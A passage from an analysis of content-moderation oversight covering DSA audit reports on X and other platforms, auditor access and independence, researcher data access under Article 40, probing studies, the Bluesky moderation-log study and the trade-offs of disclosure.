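*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by BDO, another large accounting firm, covers August 2024 to June 2025 and follows ISAE 3000. BDO gave X a positive opinion on each of the duties below.

| Duty | What BDO checked | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons (Article 17) | The templates, how software fills them in, and whether the notice to the user contained the required items | Whether the stated reasons were true |
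| Handling complaints (Article 20(4)) | Whether X recorded its grounds for a reversal, restored the post in time and told the user | Whether the complaints that X rejected should have succeeded |
| Human supervision of complaints (Article 20(6)) | Whether a qualified member of staff had made the decisions it examined | How often staff caught the software's mistakes |
| Error figures (Articles 15(1) and 42(2)) | Whether X had published accuracy indicators for each official EU language | Whether the indicators were right |
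| Fair enforcement (Article 14(4)) | Whether X's rules and terms contained suitable language | Whether X applied them fairly |

The steps BDO listed for these duties did not include reassessing removed posts, running X's software on test posts or recalculating an error rate. All these checks could have had the same results even if X had wrongly removed thousands of clips of air strikes, sent complete notices about them and had qualified staff reject the complaints.

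Checking for human supervision is still useful, because outsiders cannot see who decided a complaint. BDO examined decisions in X's complaint system and found that a qualified person was responsible for each one. An overseer could also plant known errors among the complaints to test whether that person notices them.

BDO judged X partly by standards that X had set. The law requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", which BDO defined as following X's policies. By that definition, X would almost certainly pass if it followed its own rules, even if they were unfair. Elsewhere, BDO wrote that X had "partially complied" with the duty to explain its moderation in its terms and conditions, yet gave a positive opinion and made no recommendations. This may be a drafting error, but it makes the meaning of the opinion unclear.

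Of 75 requirements, 14 concerned events that X said had not occurred during the period, so BDO examined only the procedures for them. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO found no such suspension in ten months and concluded "positive with comments" because X had a process for it. X may have suspended these users under its own terms instead, but a count of zero on a platform of that size is a reason to look further.

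BDO gave no opinion on another ten requirements because the Commission was investigating X over them. They included Article 16(6), which requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content diligently and objectively. BDO issued a negative overall opinion because of these gaps, but would otherwise have called the result positive with comments.

The audit's dates also limit what it can show. BDO found no breach of the duty to file entries in the Transparency Database, but the audit period ended on 30 June 2025. Trujillo and colleagues found that X filed almost nothing for 56 days starting on 1 July.

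### What the rise in positive opinions means

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from late 2025 with those of the year before. Positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72 to 79 percent, opinions with comments fell from 17 to 15 percent, and negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG has worked on DSA audits itself, so it is partly assessing its own work and that of its competitors.

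The overall opinions look far worse, with 19 of 23 negative, but they reveal little. If a platform had a 6 percent chance of failing each of 75 duties, independently of the others, it would have only about a 1 percent chance of passing them all. X even received a negative overall opinion without a single negative opinion on a duty. The results for particular duties are more useful:

| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
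|---|---|---|
| Telling people what became of their report (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Handling reports diligently (Article 16(6)) | 36% | 14% |
| Sending statements of reasons (Article 17(1)) | 26% | 5% |
| Telling users the outcome of a complaint (Article 20(5)) | 15% | 24% |
| Publishing complete moderation figures (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% |
| Publishing staffing and accuracy by language (Article 42(2)) | 31% | 14% |

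There are so few reports that one platform can change a figure by four or five percentage points. Most of the negative opinions on complaints concerned delays, which an auditor can establish from dates alone. Ninety percent of auditors' opinions on whether qualified staff supervise complaint decisions were positive. That is encouraging evidence about who made the decisions, but it does not measure how good the decisions were.

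Platforms have probably improved, at least in their paperwork, but the trend has other possible causes. KPMG's three percentages for 2025 add up to 100, so they leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. When an auditor withholds an opinion that would have been negative, the share of positive opinions rises. The second year also included four platforms that had not been audited before, including Stripchat, which received only positive opinions.

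The audits uncovered problems that an outsider would struggle to find. KPMG reports that auditors found published totals that did not match the platform's internal data. They also found that monitoring covered only part of the route to the Transparency Database, which led to duplicate and missing entries. These problems could have caused some of the mismatches that researchers can measure but not explain. Even checking that a figure exists can be useful, since auditors noted that some platforms had published no accuracy indicators for their automated tools, or none by language.

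Scott and Jahangir (2026) described the new round of reports in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, before all of the reports were out. The clearest change is in child safety, where most companies now compare their procedures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The consulting firm FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Auditors of moderation software have no comparable guidelines on how many wrong removals are too many.

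### Whether auditors depend on their clients

An auditor that the client chooses and pays has a reason to avoid conclusions that might lose it next year's contract. X's change of auditor is the main evidence that this happens. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X's first auditor, FTI, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on parts of a platform's duty to assess and reduce risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which gave no opinion on those duties.

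BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The guidance advises auditors in many cases to give no opinion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The stated reason is weak, because an auditor gives an opinion on the evidence it has collected and can note that others may know more. FTI reached conclusions despite the investigation. If every firm followed the guidance, an investigation would end independent scrutiny of the duties that had raised suspicion.

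As safeguards, Article 37 prohibits an auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, being paid according to the result, or auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The platform must publish the report, and the Commission, which also receives it, can investigate and fine the company itself. An auditor that overlooks an obvious breach therefore risks public embarrassment.

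The record is mixed. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasoning and was still its auditor a year later, and KPMG publicly admitted that it lacked evidence about TikTok. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X may have had other reasons for changing, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. The other 17 platforms may have kept their auditors because they were content with lenient ones, or because a new auditor would have to learn a complicated system from scratch.

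But independence would not solve the problem in BDO's table, because an auditor with no financial tie to X would also have found its enforcement fair if "fair" meant following X's policies. External standards and a required test of the software would probably improve the audits more than changing who pays for them, though the choice of auditor matters more once the audits include a demanding test.

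### How much access an auditor needs

A right of access is worth little if the auditor does not use it or the platform resists. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, in *Making Audits Meaningful*, recall that US regulators ordered Facebook in 2012 to submit to outside audits of how it oversaw app developers' security practices. The auditor, PwC, referred only to Facebook's public policies in its report. Access to a moderation system can take three main forms:

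| Access | What the auditor can do | A failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit posts and record the verdicts or scores | The software removes documentary clips with Arabic captions more often than those with German ones |
| Logs and documents | Trace real decisions and read the policy text, thresholds and internal test results | Somebody lowered a threshold, or nobody tested the model in Slovak |
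| Model and training data | Examine the model's calculations, search systematically for posts that fool it, and look through its training examples | The model treats smoke as a sign of violence because it was common in the violent training clips |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. Testers who see only outputs can easily miss failures they did not think to look for and have difficulty finding the cause of those they do find. With access to the model's internal workings, they can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model reaches its results and retrain it to see what else it can do. The researchers also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own tests.

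Part of this applies to moderation. An auditor or platform team that tests only known slogans will miss new ones. With access to the model's internal workings, the auditor could search for small edits that let a banned film get past the filter, and might find them before the people who want to spread it do. The engineer also could not tell from counting the errors on Arabic clips whether the captions, the smoke or the training labels caused them.

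But Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with advanced AI systems, where a single rare output can be very dangerous. In moderation, the most important question is often how many ordinary posts the software gets wrong. Auditors can answer it with a random sample of decisions, the posts themselves and reliable labels, without inspecting the model's internals. Retraining a chatbot may reveal an ability that doesn't normally show in its output, but a classifier that only scores videos has few such hidden abilities.

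The model is also only one component of a moderation system. The fault in the Colombian cartoon case lay in a bank of banned images, so an auditor who studied only the classifier would not have found it. And a platform that rents a language model from another company may not have access to its internal workings. Most audits of moderation should therefore start with logs, documents and test posts. Access to the model itself is worth its greater cost and security risk when those sources reveal a pattern that nobody can explain.

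### What the auditor should ask for

Bloch-Wehba and colleagues point out that code alone does not allow a regulator to judge a system. The auditor also needs to know what the developers were trying to achieve, what they assumed and how well the result performs. For a moderation model, that means requesting at least the following:

| Item | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy text or prompt that the model receives | The public rules exempt footage that documents violence, but the prompt omits the exemption |
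| The model version behind each decision | The platform tested one version and used another |
| The thresholds for each rule and language, with the reasons for them | The software removes Arabic posts at 0.85 and German ones only at 0.95 |
| The labelled test sets, and where the labels came from | The test contains no war footage, or posts on which the model was trained |
| The instructions for reviewers and labellers | Reviewers learn a stricter rule than users can read, and the model learns it from them |
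| The change log, with dates and approvals | Wrong removals doubled on the day of an update, or somebody relaxed a threshold just before the audit |
| The records behind the published error figures | The figure leaves out posts that the platform restored on appeal |

Some of these items are useful only in combination. For example, a jump in successful appeals on 12 March is hard to interpret until the auditor sees in the change log that a new model version was introduced on 11 March. The auditor can then run the same test posts through both versions, if the platform has kept the old one. If it has not, the auditor knows when the errors began but can no longer check whether the update caused them.

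The test sets need care because they can make a poor model look good. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 clips in a test set were also in the training data. If the model judges all 300 correctly and gets 80 percent of the other 700 right, its measured accuracy is 86 percent, although its accuracy on new clips is 80 percent. An auditor can find the overlap by comparing the two lists of files. Better still, the auditor can bring some test posts that the platform has never seen, labeled by people who do not work for it.

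None of this requires a new right of access, since the delegated regulation already covers data, algorithmic systems and testing environments. But it lets auditors choose their own methods, so an audit can meet the formal requirements without using most of the items on this list.

### What Ofcom can demand

The United Kingdom relies less on a yearly audit and more on its communications regulator, Ofcom. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a platform to hand over existing information or produce new information. It can also require the company to run a test or demonstration, and can watch remotely as the system runs. For example, Ofcom could ask a platform to run the 800 clips of air strikes through its software. It can also interview staff, enter premises and conduct its own audit. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide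 revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert appointed either by Ofcom or by the company with Ofcom's approval. The company pays in either case. Under Article 37 the platform both chooses and pays its auditor, whereas here Ofcom has the final say over who examines the company.

EU regulators have similar powers. Under Article 40(3) of the DSA, they can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. But BDO found that X had received no request under that provision during the audit period. The Commission can also request information under other articles. It had sent 58 such requests by the time of KPMG's analysis, relatively few of them about content moderation.

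In Britain, Ofcom has to decide that a system deserves attention before it asks for a test, and it need not publish what it learns. The EU's Article 37 audits take place every year whether or not anyone suspects a fault, and the public can read at least a redacted version. The Commission could combine the two approaches without new legislation by specifying a few behavioural tests for every auditor to run, such as a fresh review of randomly chosen removals in each official language.

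## Testing a moderation system from the outside

Auditors can inspect a platform's software under contract, and regulators can order the company to run tests. University researchers can do neither. They can request data under Article 40 of the DSA, submit test posts and record what happens, or study a platform that publishes its moderation decisions. Data requests depend heavily on the platform's cooperation, and test posts depend on it much less. Studying moderation decisions requires hardly any cooperation once they have been published.

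### Public data and its gaps

Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of data access. They apply to the platform itself for public data, such as posts anyone can see. For non-public data, such as removed posts or the log of automated decisions, they need a national regulator to approve them as vetted researchers. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells them to consider first whether public data would be enough.

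Public data is often not enough for studying moderation errors. It can reveal violations that the software missed, because those posts are still online, but a wrongly removed post is no longer public. If a platform took down a clip of an air strike, a researcher who had saved its address could see that it was gone, but not whether the platform had removed it or the user had deleted it.

The official research tools also omit much of what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit with test accounts during the 2024 US presidential and 2025 German federal elections. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed these accounts, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research interfaces. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49 percent of the posts.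 On TikTok, between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often for breaking the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political content.

The interfaces also withheld much of the data attached to each post. TikTok sent 186 data fields to a user's browser but offered researchers only 32. The fields missing from the two platforms' interfaces included moderation labels and markers for posts with reduced reach. A researcher could download a post about a war without learning that the software had demoted it. Privacy gives platforms some reason to exclude small accounts, whose owners may not expect anyone to study them, but it hardly explains why the platforms withhold their own moderation labels.

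### The fine on X and the findings on Meta and TikTok

Researchers had complained for some time about access to platform data. Tessa and colleagues noted in 2025 that application forms were hard to find and that platforms' replies were slow and vague. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. Pingen (2026) lists three grounds in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*: misleading blue checkmarks, a deficient advertising archive and the failure to give researchers effective access to public data.

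X's failure on research access accounted for €40 million of the fine. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned scraping (automatically collecting posts from the website) in its terms. X argued that the data was confidential, although it sold equivalent access for $5,000 a month. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or reject researchers because of their affiliation or location.

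In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient because of its audit measures. Bekavac and Palmieri share the concern. An auditor who checks only that X has an application form and charges no fee could approve an interface that omits half of what users see.

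In October 2025, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable public data. These findings do not appear to have led to a final decision. When the Commission summarised its enforcement of data access in May 2026, it mentioned the fine on X and commitments from AliExpress, but no decision on Meta or TikTok. According to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026), the commitments that spared Meta a fine in November 2026 concern reporting and appeals. After preliminary findings, a company can inspect the Commission's file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), which concerns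 a separate case about scam advertisements.

Approval rates are a poor guide to the quality of access. A post on media scholar Axel Bruns's blog, Snurblog, reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. But the researchers TikTok approves use the interface that leaves out 154 of 186 data fields.

### Applying for non-public data

The law has promised vetted researchers access to non-public data since 2022, but the procedure became usable only in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the following steps:

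1. **Choosing the data.** Platforms must publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, but researchers may also ask for data outside it. The regulation's own examples include changelogs of moderation systems and archives of moderated content.
2. **Applying.** Researchers apply through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the data is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights.
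3. **The regulator's decision.** The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days, which it can extend if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that fixes the date and form of access. For sensitive data, this may be a secure environment in which researchers can analyse the data but not take it away.
4. **Objections.** The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.
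5. **Mediation.** If the regulator rejects the objection, the platform can request mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part.

The regulator's decision and a full mediation can take up to 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting extensions or the time taken to decide on the objection.

In principle, an outsider could use this procedure to get the data needed to measure precision, such as a random sample of videos removed for violence, with their captions, scores and thresholds.

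The procedure has produced little so far. The regulators began assessing applications in late October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. They had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none when Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS gave a conference talk on 16 September, according to Bruns's summary of the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). By then the 80-working-day deadline had passed even for applications filed in mid-May, so the regulators had presumably rejected each of the 49 applications, extended its deadline or missed it.

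Some of the delay comes with any new procedure, and regulators have good reason to check how researchers will protect removed posts. But the workload is also uneven, because Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Weller also described platforms' data catalogues as superficial, which makes it hard to request the right data, and researchers who want to compare several platforms must apply separately for each. To help later applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi published an account of their rejected application in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

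### Probing with test posts

Researchers who cannot get data can submit content for which they already know the right answer and see how the system responds. They can do this through moderation services that companies sell to other websites, or with accounts on the platform itself.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five widely used commercial services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, with about five million queries based on four datasets. All five services missed implicit hate speech, which uses coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. They also flagged too many harmless posts, including posts with slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed and replies that opposed hate speech. The services often relied on words that merely name a group, such as "black". OpenAI's and Amazon's services performed slightly better than the others.

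Probing is well suited to finding the cause of an error because the researcher controls the input. If replacing "black" with "tall" in a harmless sentence lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2, the word "black" caused the high score. A researcher who only has real posts must compare texts that differ in many ways.

Tests on a live platform can also include its human reviewers and reporting forms. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X from test accounts, then reported half as copyright infringements and half as nudity shared without consent. X removed every image reported for copyright within 25 hours and left the others up for more than three weeks. The images were comparable, so the choice of form explains the difference. The test does not show whether software or people handled the reports.

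Researchers cannot measure how often a system errs in ordinary use by submitting test posts, because they choose how many of the posts are harmful and how difficult they are to classify. Suppose a service catches 80 percent of hateful test posts and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones that experts chose because they resemble hate speech. On a platform where 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, the service would catch 80. If it also flagged 20 percent of the other 9,900, its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, would be about 4 percent. But most harmless posts don't resemble hate speech. If the service flagged only 0.2 percent of the 9,900, its precision would be about 80 percent, and the test result could be the same.

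The result also applies only until the company updates its model, which it can do without telling anyone. Uploading test posts may break a platform's terms or expose real users to harmful material, and the platform may suspend the accounts before the test ends. The Commission's decision on X protects researchers who collect public data, but it would be hard to argue that it also covers fake accounts that post banned content.

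Testing a commercial moderation service may not show how a platform that buys it moderates content, because the platform chooses its own thresholds and adds its own rules. Measuring the effect of those choices requires a platform whose real decisions are public.

### A platform with a public log

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes a stream of new posts and a log of its moderation decisions. Its moderation service mostly labels posts instead of deleting them. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows it normally. If the woman had posted her clip there, it would probably have received the label "graphic-media" within seconds, and other users would have seen a warning before the clip. Anyone could have looked up the label, the time and the clip.

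In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the log for all of 2025. It contained 18.3 million labels, 15.7 million of them on posts. The researchers could retrieve the posts behind 10.68 million labels, of which 7.4 million were "porn".

The log does not record whether a person or a program applied a label, so the researchers used the delay between the post and the label as a proxy. They then checked 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was harmful under Bluesky's policies, and a third decided when those two disagreed.

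| Label | Median delay | Posts judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 94% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Sexual (figurative, such as drawings) | 10.8 days | 95% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 51% |

(The paper's introduction gives a median of 7.1 seconds for "porn", but either figure points to software.)

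A delay of a few seconds is strong evidence of automation, because no person could review millions of posts that fast. A delay of days is weaker evidence of human review, because the post may have waited until somebody reported it, or a program may have scanned old posts again. The researchers' interpretation is supported for most labels by Bluesky's transparency report, in which the company reports that people apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". The exception is the label for figurative sexual content, which Bluesky reported was never applied by people in 2025, despite the long delays. Bluesky had explained in an earlier report that this label was mostly used after users appealed against an automated label on their art. The delay therefore did reflect human work, but on appeals rather than first decisions.

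### Precision and recall on Bluesky

Overall, the annotators agreed that 83.7 percent of the labelled posts were harmful. This precision figure gives each label about the same weight, which makes it the fairer summary of how the service handles different kinds of harm. However, Bluesky applied "porn" more than 30 times as often as "rude". Weighting the nine results by how often each label appears in the data raises precision to about 95 percent, which better describes a typical label.

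The low result for "rude" may be due as much to the annotators as to Bluesky. Of the sampled posts with that label, 97 percent were replies, and the annotators saw them without the posts they answered, while Bluesky's moderators may have seen the whole conversation. Without that context, "You people never learn" may be an insult or a joke between friends. Across all labels, the annotators agreed with Bluesky on 91 percent of original posts but only 72 percent of replies.

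To measure recall, the researchers drew another 1,000 posts at random from everything users had posted. The annotators judged 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of about 22 percent. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 41 percent. All six were among the ten harmful posts that fell under Bluesky's mostly automated labels. It had labelled none of the other 17, which is plausible because human moderators can't read every post and mainly review those that others report.

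The recall figure also depends on the annotators' standard. They were researchers on the study, so they knew what it was meant to measure, and they applied short public definitions. They agreed on 91 percent of the posts, but two people can share an interpretation that Bluesky's moderators reject. If they considered more posts rude than Bluesky does, some of the 17 misses were differences of opinion. The estimate would be more convincing if independent annotators saw whole conversations and did not know which posts had labels. The posts are public, so another team could do this without asking Bluesky.

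The log also showed wrong labels that no one would have found in a table of totals. Software had applied the label "self-harm" to posts with an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which users had shared to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. As with the removed air-strike clip, the software detected the injury but not the reason for showing it. Bluesky also records when it withdraws a label, which it did 206,724 times for posts in the data. Like counts of successful appeals elsewhere, this figure includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

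### Rebuilding Bluesky's software

Singh and colleagues then combined the public log with probing to find out why the software missed harmful images. Bluesky sends images to Hive, a company that sells a classifier. Hive returns scores for 128 classes, such as "human corpse" or "very bloody", and Bluesky's Automod program converts 16 of these scores into labels using fixed thresholds. Bluesky published Automod's code in 2024, so the researchers could rebuild the process with their own access to Hive.

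Researchers tested their copy of Bluesky's automatic labelling system on 336 images that Bluesky had labelled and, for each one, the most similar unlabelled image from a collection of 40 million posts. The copy flagged 311 of the labelled images, or 93 percent, which they took as evidence that it was reliable. But it also flagged 47 of the unlabelled images. In total it disagreed with Bluesky's system on 72 of the 672 images, or 11 percent, and a researcher who had tested only the copy would have been wrong about those images. The unlabelled images were unusually difficult, so the copy would probably do better on ordinary posts. The copy may differ from the real system because Hive offers individual developers a different version from the one it offers large customers, and because Bluesky may have changed its rules since 2024.

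Neither system had flagged the remaining 289 images, and the annotators judged 36 of these harmful. In 22 cases, a relevant score was below Automod's threshold. In the other 14, Hive had given a high score to a class that Automod ignores. Outsiders had thus traced individual errors to a threshold or a missing rule, which dispute bodies can rarely do. Bluesky could catch the 22 images by lowering its thresholds, though this would reduce precision somewhat.

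### What stayed hidden on Bluesky

Even on Bluesky, outsiders could not see why a moderator had called a post rude, who had reported it, or how many posts moderators had reviewed and left alone. Without that last number, nobody outside the company can calculate how often its reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Hive's classifier is also secret, so the researchers could see that it had scored an image below the threshold, but not why.

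The analysis left out nearly a third of the labels on posts because the posts could no longer be retrieved. Users had deleted some of these posts, and the deleted posts may differ from those that remained. Bluesky runs separate services that hide content to comply with national laws. These services issued only 115 labels in 2025, for Germany, Turkey and Brazil, but Bluesky does not publish definitions for these labels, and users can't switch them off.

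Bluesky's example may be hard for other platforms to copy. A public log that links to every labelled post works when the post stays online behind a warning. Letting anyone retrieve a removed threat or intimate picture from the log would defeat the purpose of removing it.

### Moderation models that anyone can run

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight moderation models, which anyone can download and run. Given a written policy and a text, they return a verdict with their reasoning. They cannot process images, so they could classify the caption of the air-strike clip but not the footage. Singh and colleagues suggest that models that process both a policy and an image could avoid the rigid thresholds that caused Bluesky's misses.

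With an open-weight model, a researcher can run the same 400 captions in Arabic and German and compare the verdicts. She can also delete the policy's exception for documentation and run them again. If almost all the verdicts stay the same, the exception had little effect on them. The developer can't block her account or replace the model partway through, and another team can repeat the test years later on the same version.

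But these tests only show how the model behaves, and the platform's moderation may differ. The platform may have trained the model further, given it a stricter internal policy or failed to send it the captions. A hash match may remove the clip before it reaches the model, or a reviewer may overrule the model's decision. Even if a platform names its model and publishes the policy text, an outsider has to compare the rerun with real decisions, as Singh and colleagues did with Bluesky's labels. Their copy used the published rules and the same supplier, but it still differed from the system in use.

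### What each method can prove

| Question | Data under Article 40 | Probing | Public log | Rerunning an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often are removals or labels wrong? | Yes, with a random sample of removed posts | No | Yes, for posts that remain available | No |
| How many violations does the system miss? | Partly from public data, better with non-public data | No | Yes, with a large enough random sample | No |
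| Does one feature, such as an Arabic caption, change the verdict? | Only by comparing similar posts | Yes, for the system tested | Only by comparing similar posts | Yes, for that model |
| Did a person make the decision? | Yes, if the log records it | No | Only indirectly, from delays | No |
| Can another team repeat the test? | Only with its own access | Only until the system changes | Yes, while the posts remain available | Yes |

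Only data under Article 40 could answer the first two questions for the largest platforms, and regulators had not approved any access to non-public data by mid-September 2026. Probing can help researchers obtain it. An applicant has to show that the data is necessary and proportionate, which is difficult when nobody outside the company knows what it contains. If test clips with Arabic captions disappear more often than identical clips with German ones, the researcher has a specific reason to request removed videos in those two languages and can limit the request to them.

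## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

To meet even a narrow request for removed videos, a platform has to hand over other people's posts. Disclosure nearly always has some such drawback, which depends on who receives the information. Publishing a removal threshold on a website might help spammers, but sharing it with a regulator in confidence would not.

### Whether disclosure helps people break the rules

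Platforms often defend secrecy by arguing that rule-breakers would adapt to whatever they learned, and people do adapt. In the 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video. Its software blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, so roughly one in five got past the first check. Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions, though some came from people who had simply filmed a screen.

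Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied adaptation over a longer period in *#thyghgapp* (2016), using 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their hashtags, users switched to variants, and the communities that did so had 15 to 30 percent more participation and support.

Nobody had given these users thresholds or code, but they could see which posts and tags disappeared. Secrecy therefore doesn't prevent adaptation. The objection depends on how much more adaptation disclosure would have caused, which neither case shows. Bluesky's published thresholds would be a poor guide even if somebody had measured evasion before and after publication, because users have less reason to evade a label than a removal.

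A platform can address much of the objection by separating the items that help rule-breakers from those that don't. Rule-breakers can use an exact threshold or a list of banned files to avoid detection, but they learn nothing new from a notice that cites the exception for documentary footage, because the exception is already in the public rules. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the software caught 360 violations and wrongly removed 40 posts. If publishing the threshold let one in twenty of the 360 violations through, 18 more would stay online, and the 40 users would gain little, since their appeals depend on the rule. An auditor who learned the threshold in confidence could look for the cause of the 40 errors without helping rule-breakers avoid detection. The platform could also publish old thresholds after replacing them.

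### Private posts, trade secrets and reviewers' names

Removed posts can contain other people's private data, and deleting the uploader's name does not make the posts anonymous. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Researchers can misuse data too. An academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica then obtained it.

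The AOL and Facebook cases are better arguments for controlling access to data than for refusing it. AOL put its file on the open web, and Facebook let the quiz collect data about users' friends with few checks. The vetting and secure environments under Article 40 of the DSA are meant to prevent both mistakes. YouTube's complaint that an appeal body lacked privacy safeguards is likewise a reason to agree on safeguards. Overall error rates contain no posts, so privacy is hardly a reason to withhold them.

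The case for trade secrecy is strongest for the model itself, since a competitor who obtained it would save the cost of training one. It is weaker for a policy prompt, which should largely repeat the public rules. Even the model can be shown to an auditor bound by confidentiality, and a judge or regulator can examine secret material privately, as in the Dun & Bradstreet and Mekić cases. Secrets that belong to a supplier are harder to deal with. Bluesky can't hand over Hive's classifier, but a company buying such a service could insist on audit rights in the contract.

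Disclosing reviewers' identities can put them in danger. In 2017 The Guardian reported that a bug had exposed the identities of more than 1,000 Facebook moderators to people whose content they had policed, including suspected terrorists. Facebook judged six members of its counter-terrorism team in Dublin to be at high risk. However, an overseer rarely needs names. With a code for each reviewer, their language skills and their decision times, an overseer can see that one person approves everything within two seconds. For languages with few reviewers, even this information can identify someone. For example, a public error rate for Meta's Maltese-language reviewers would describe a single person. Meta could give that figure to a regulator instead of publishing it.

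### Small services and empty formalities

Measuring errors takes up a larger share of staff time at a small service, because the necessary sample is about as large as on a big platform. Six weeks of re-reviewing by one person would barely affect a company with thousands of reviewers, but it would leave a forum with a single moderator unmoderated for that time.

The DSA therefore exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million from transparency reports and the Transparency Database. Only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo audits and give vetted researchers access to data. Even small services must send statements of reasons, which is defensible because whoever removes a post already knows why. A small service can also publish a rougher estimate of its precision. If its precision were near 96 percent, a sample of about 100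 posts would give a margin of error of four percentage points.

Another objection is that disclosure can be expensive and still change nothing. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford listed ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. Among other things, they argued that information achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it, that companies can hide important facts in a mass of disclosures, and that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it. They recommended examining how people, institutions and software work together, rather than only the algorithm itself.

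Experience with the DSA supports much of this. Scott and Jahangir describe the platforms' risk assessments and audit reports as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. X's auditor checked templates without reassessing removed posts. The legal scholar Daphne Keller added in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that standardised reports and audits may lead platforms to favour whatever is easy to count.

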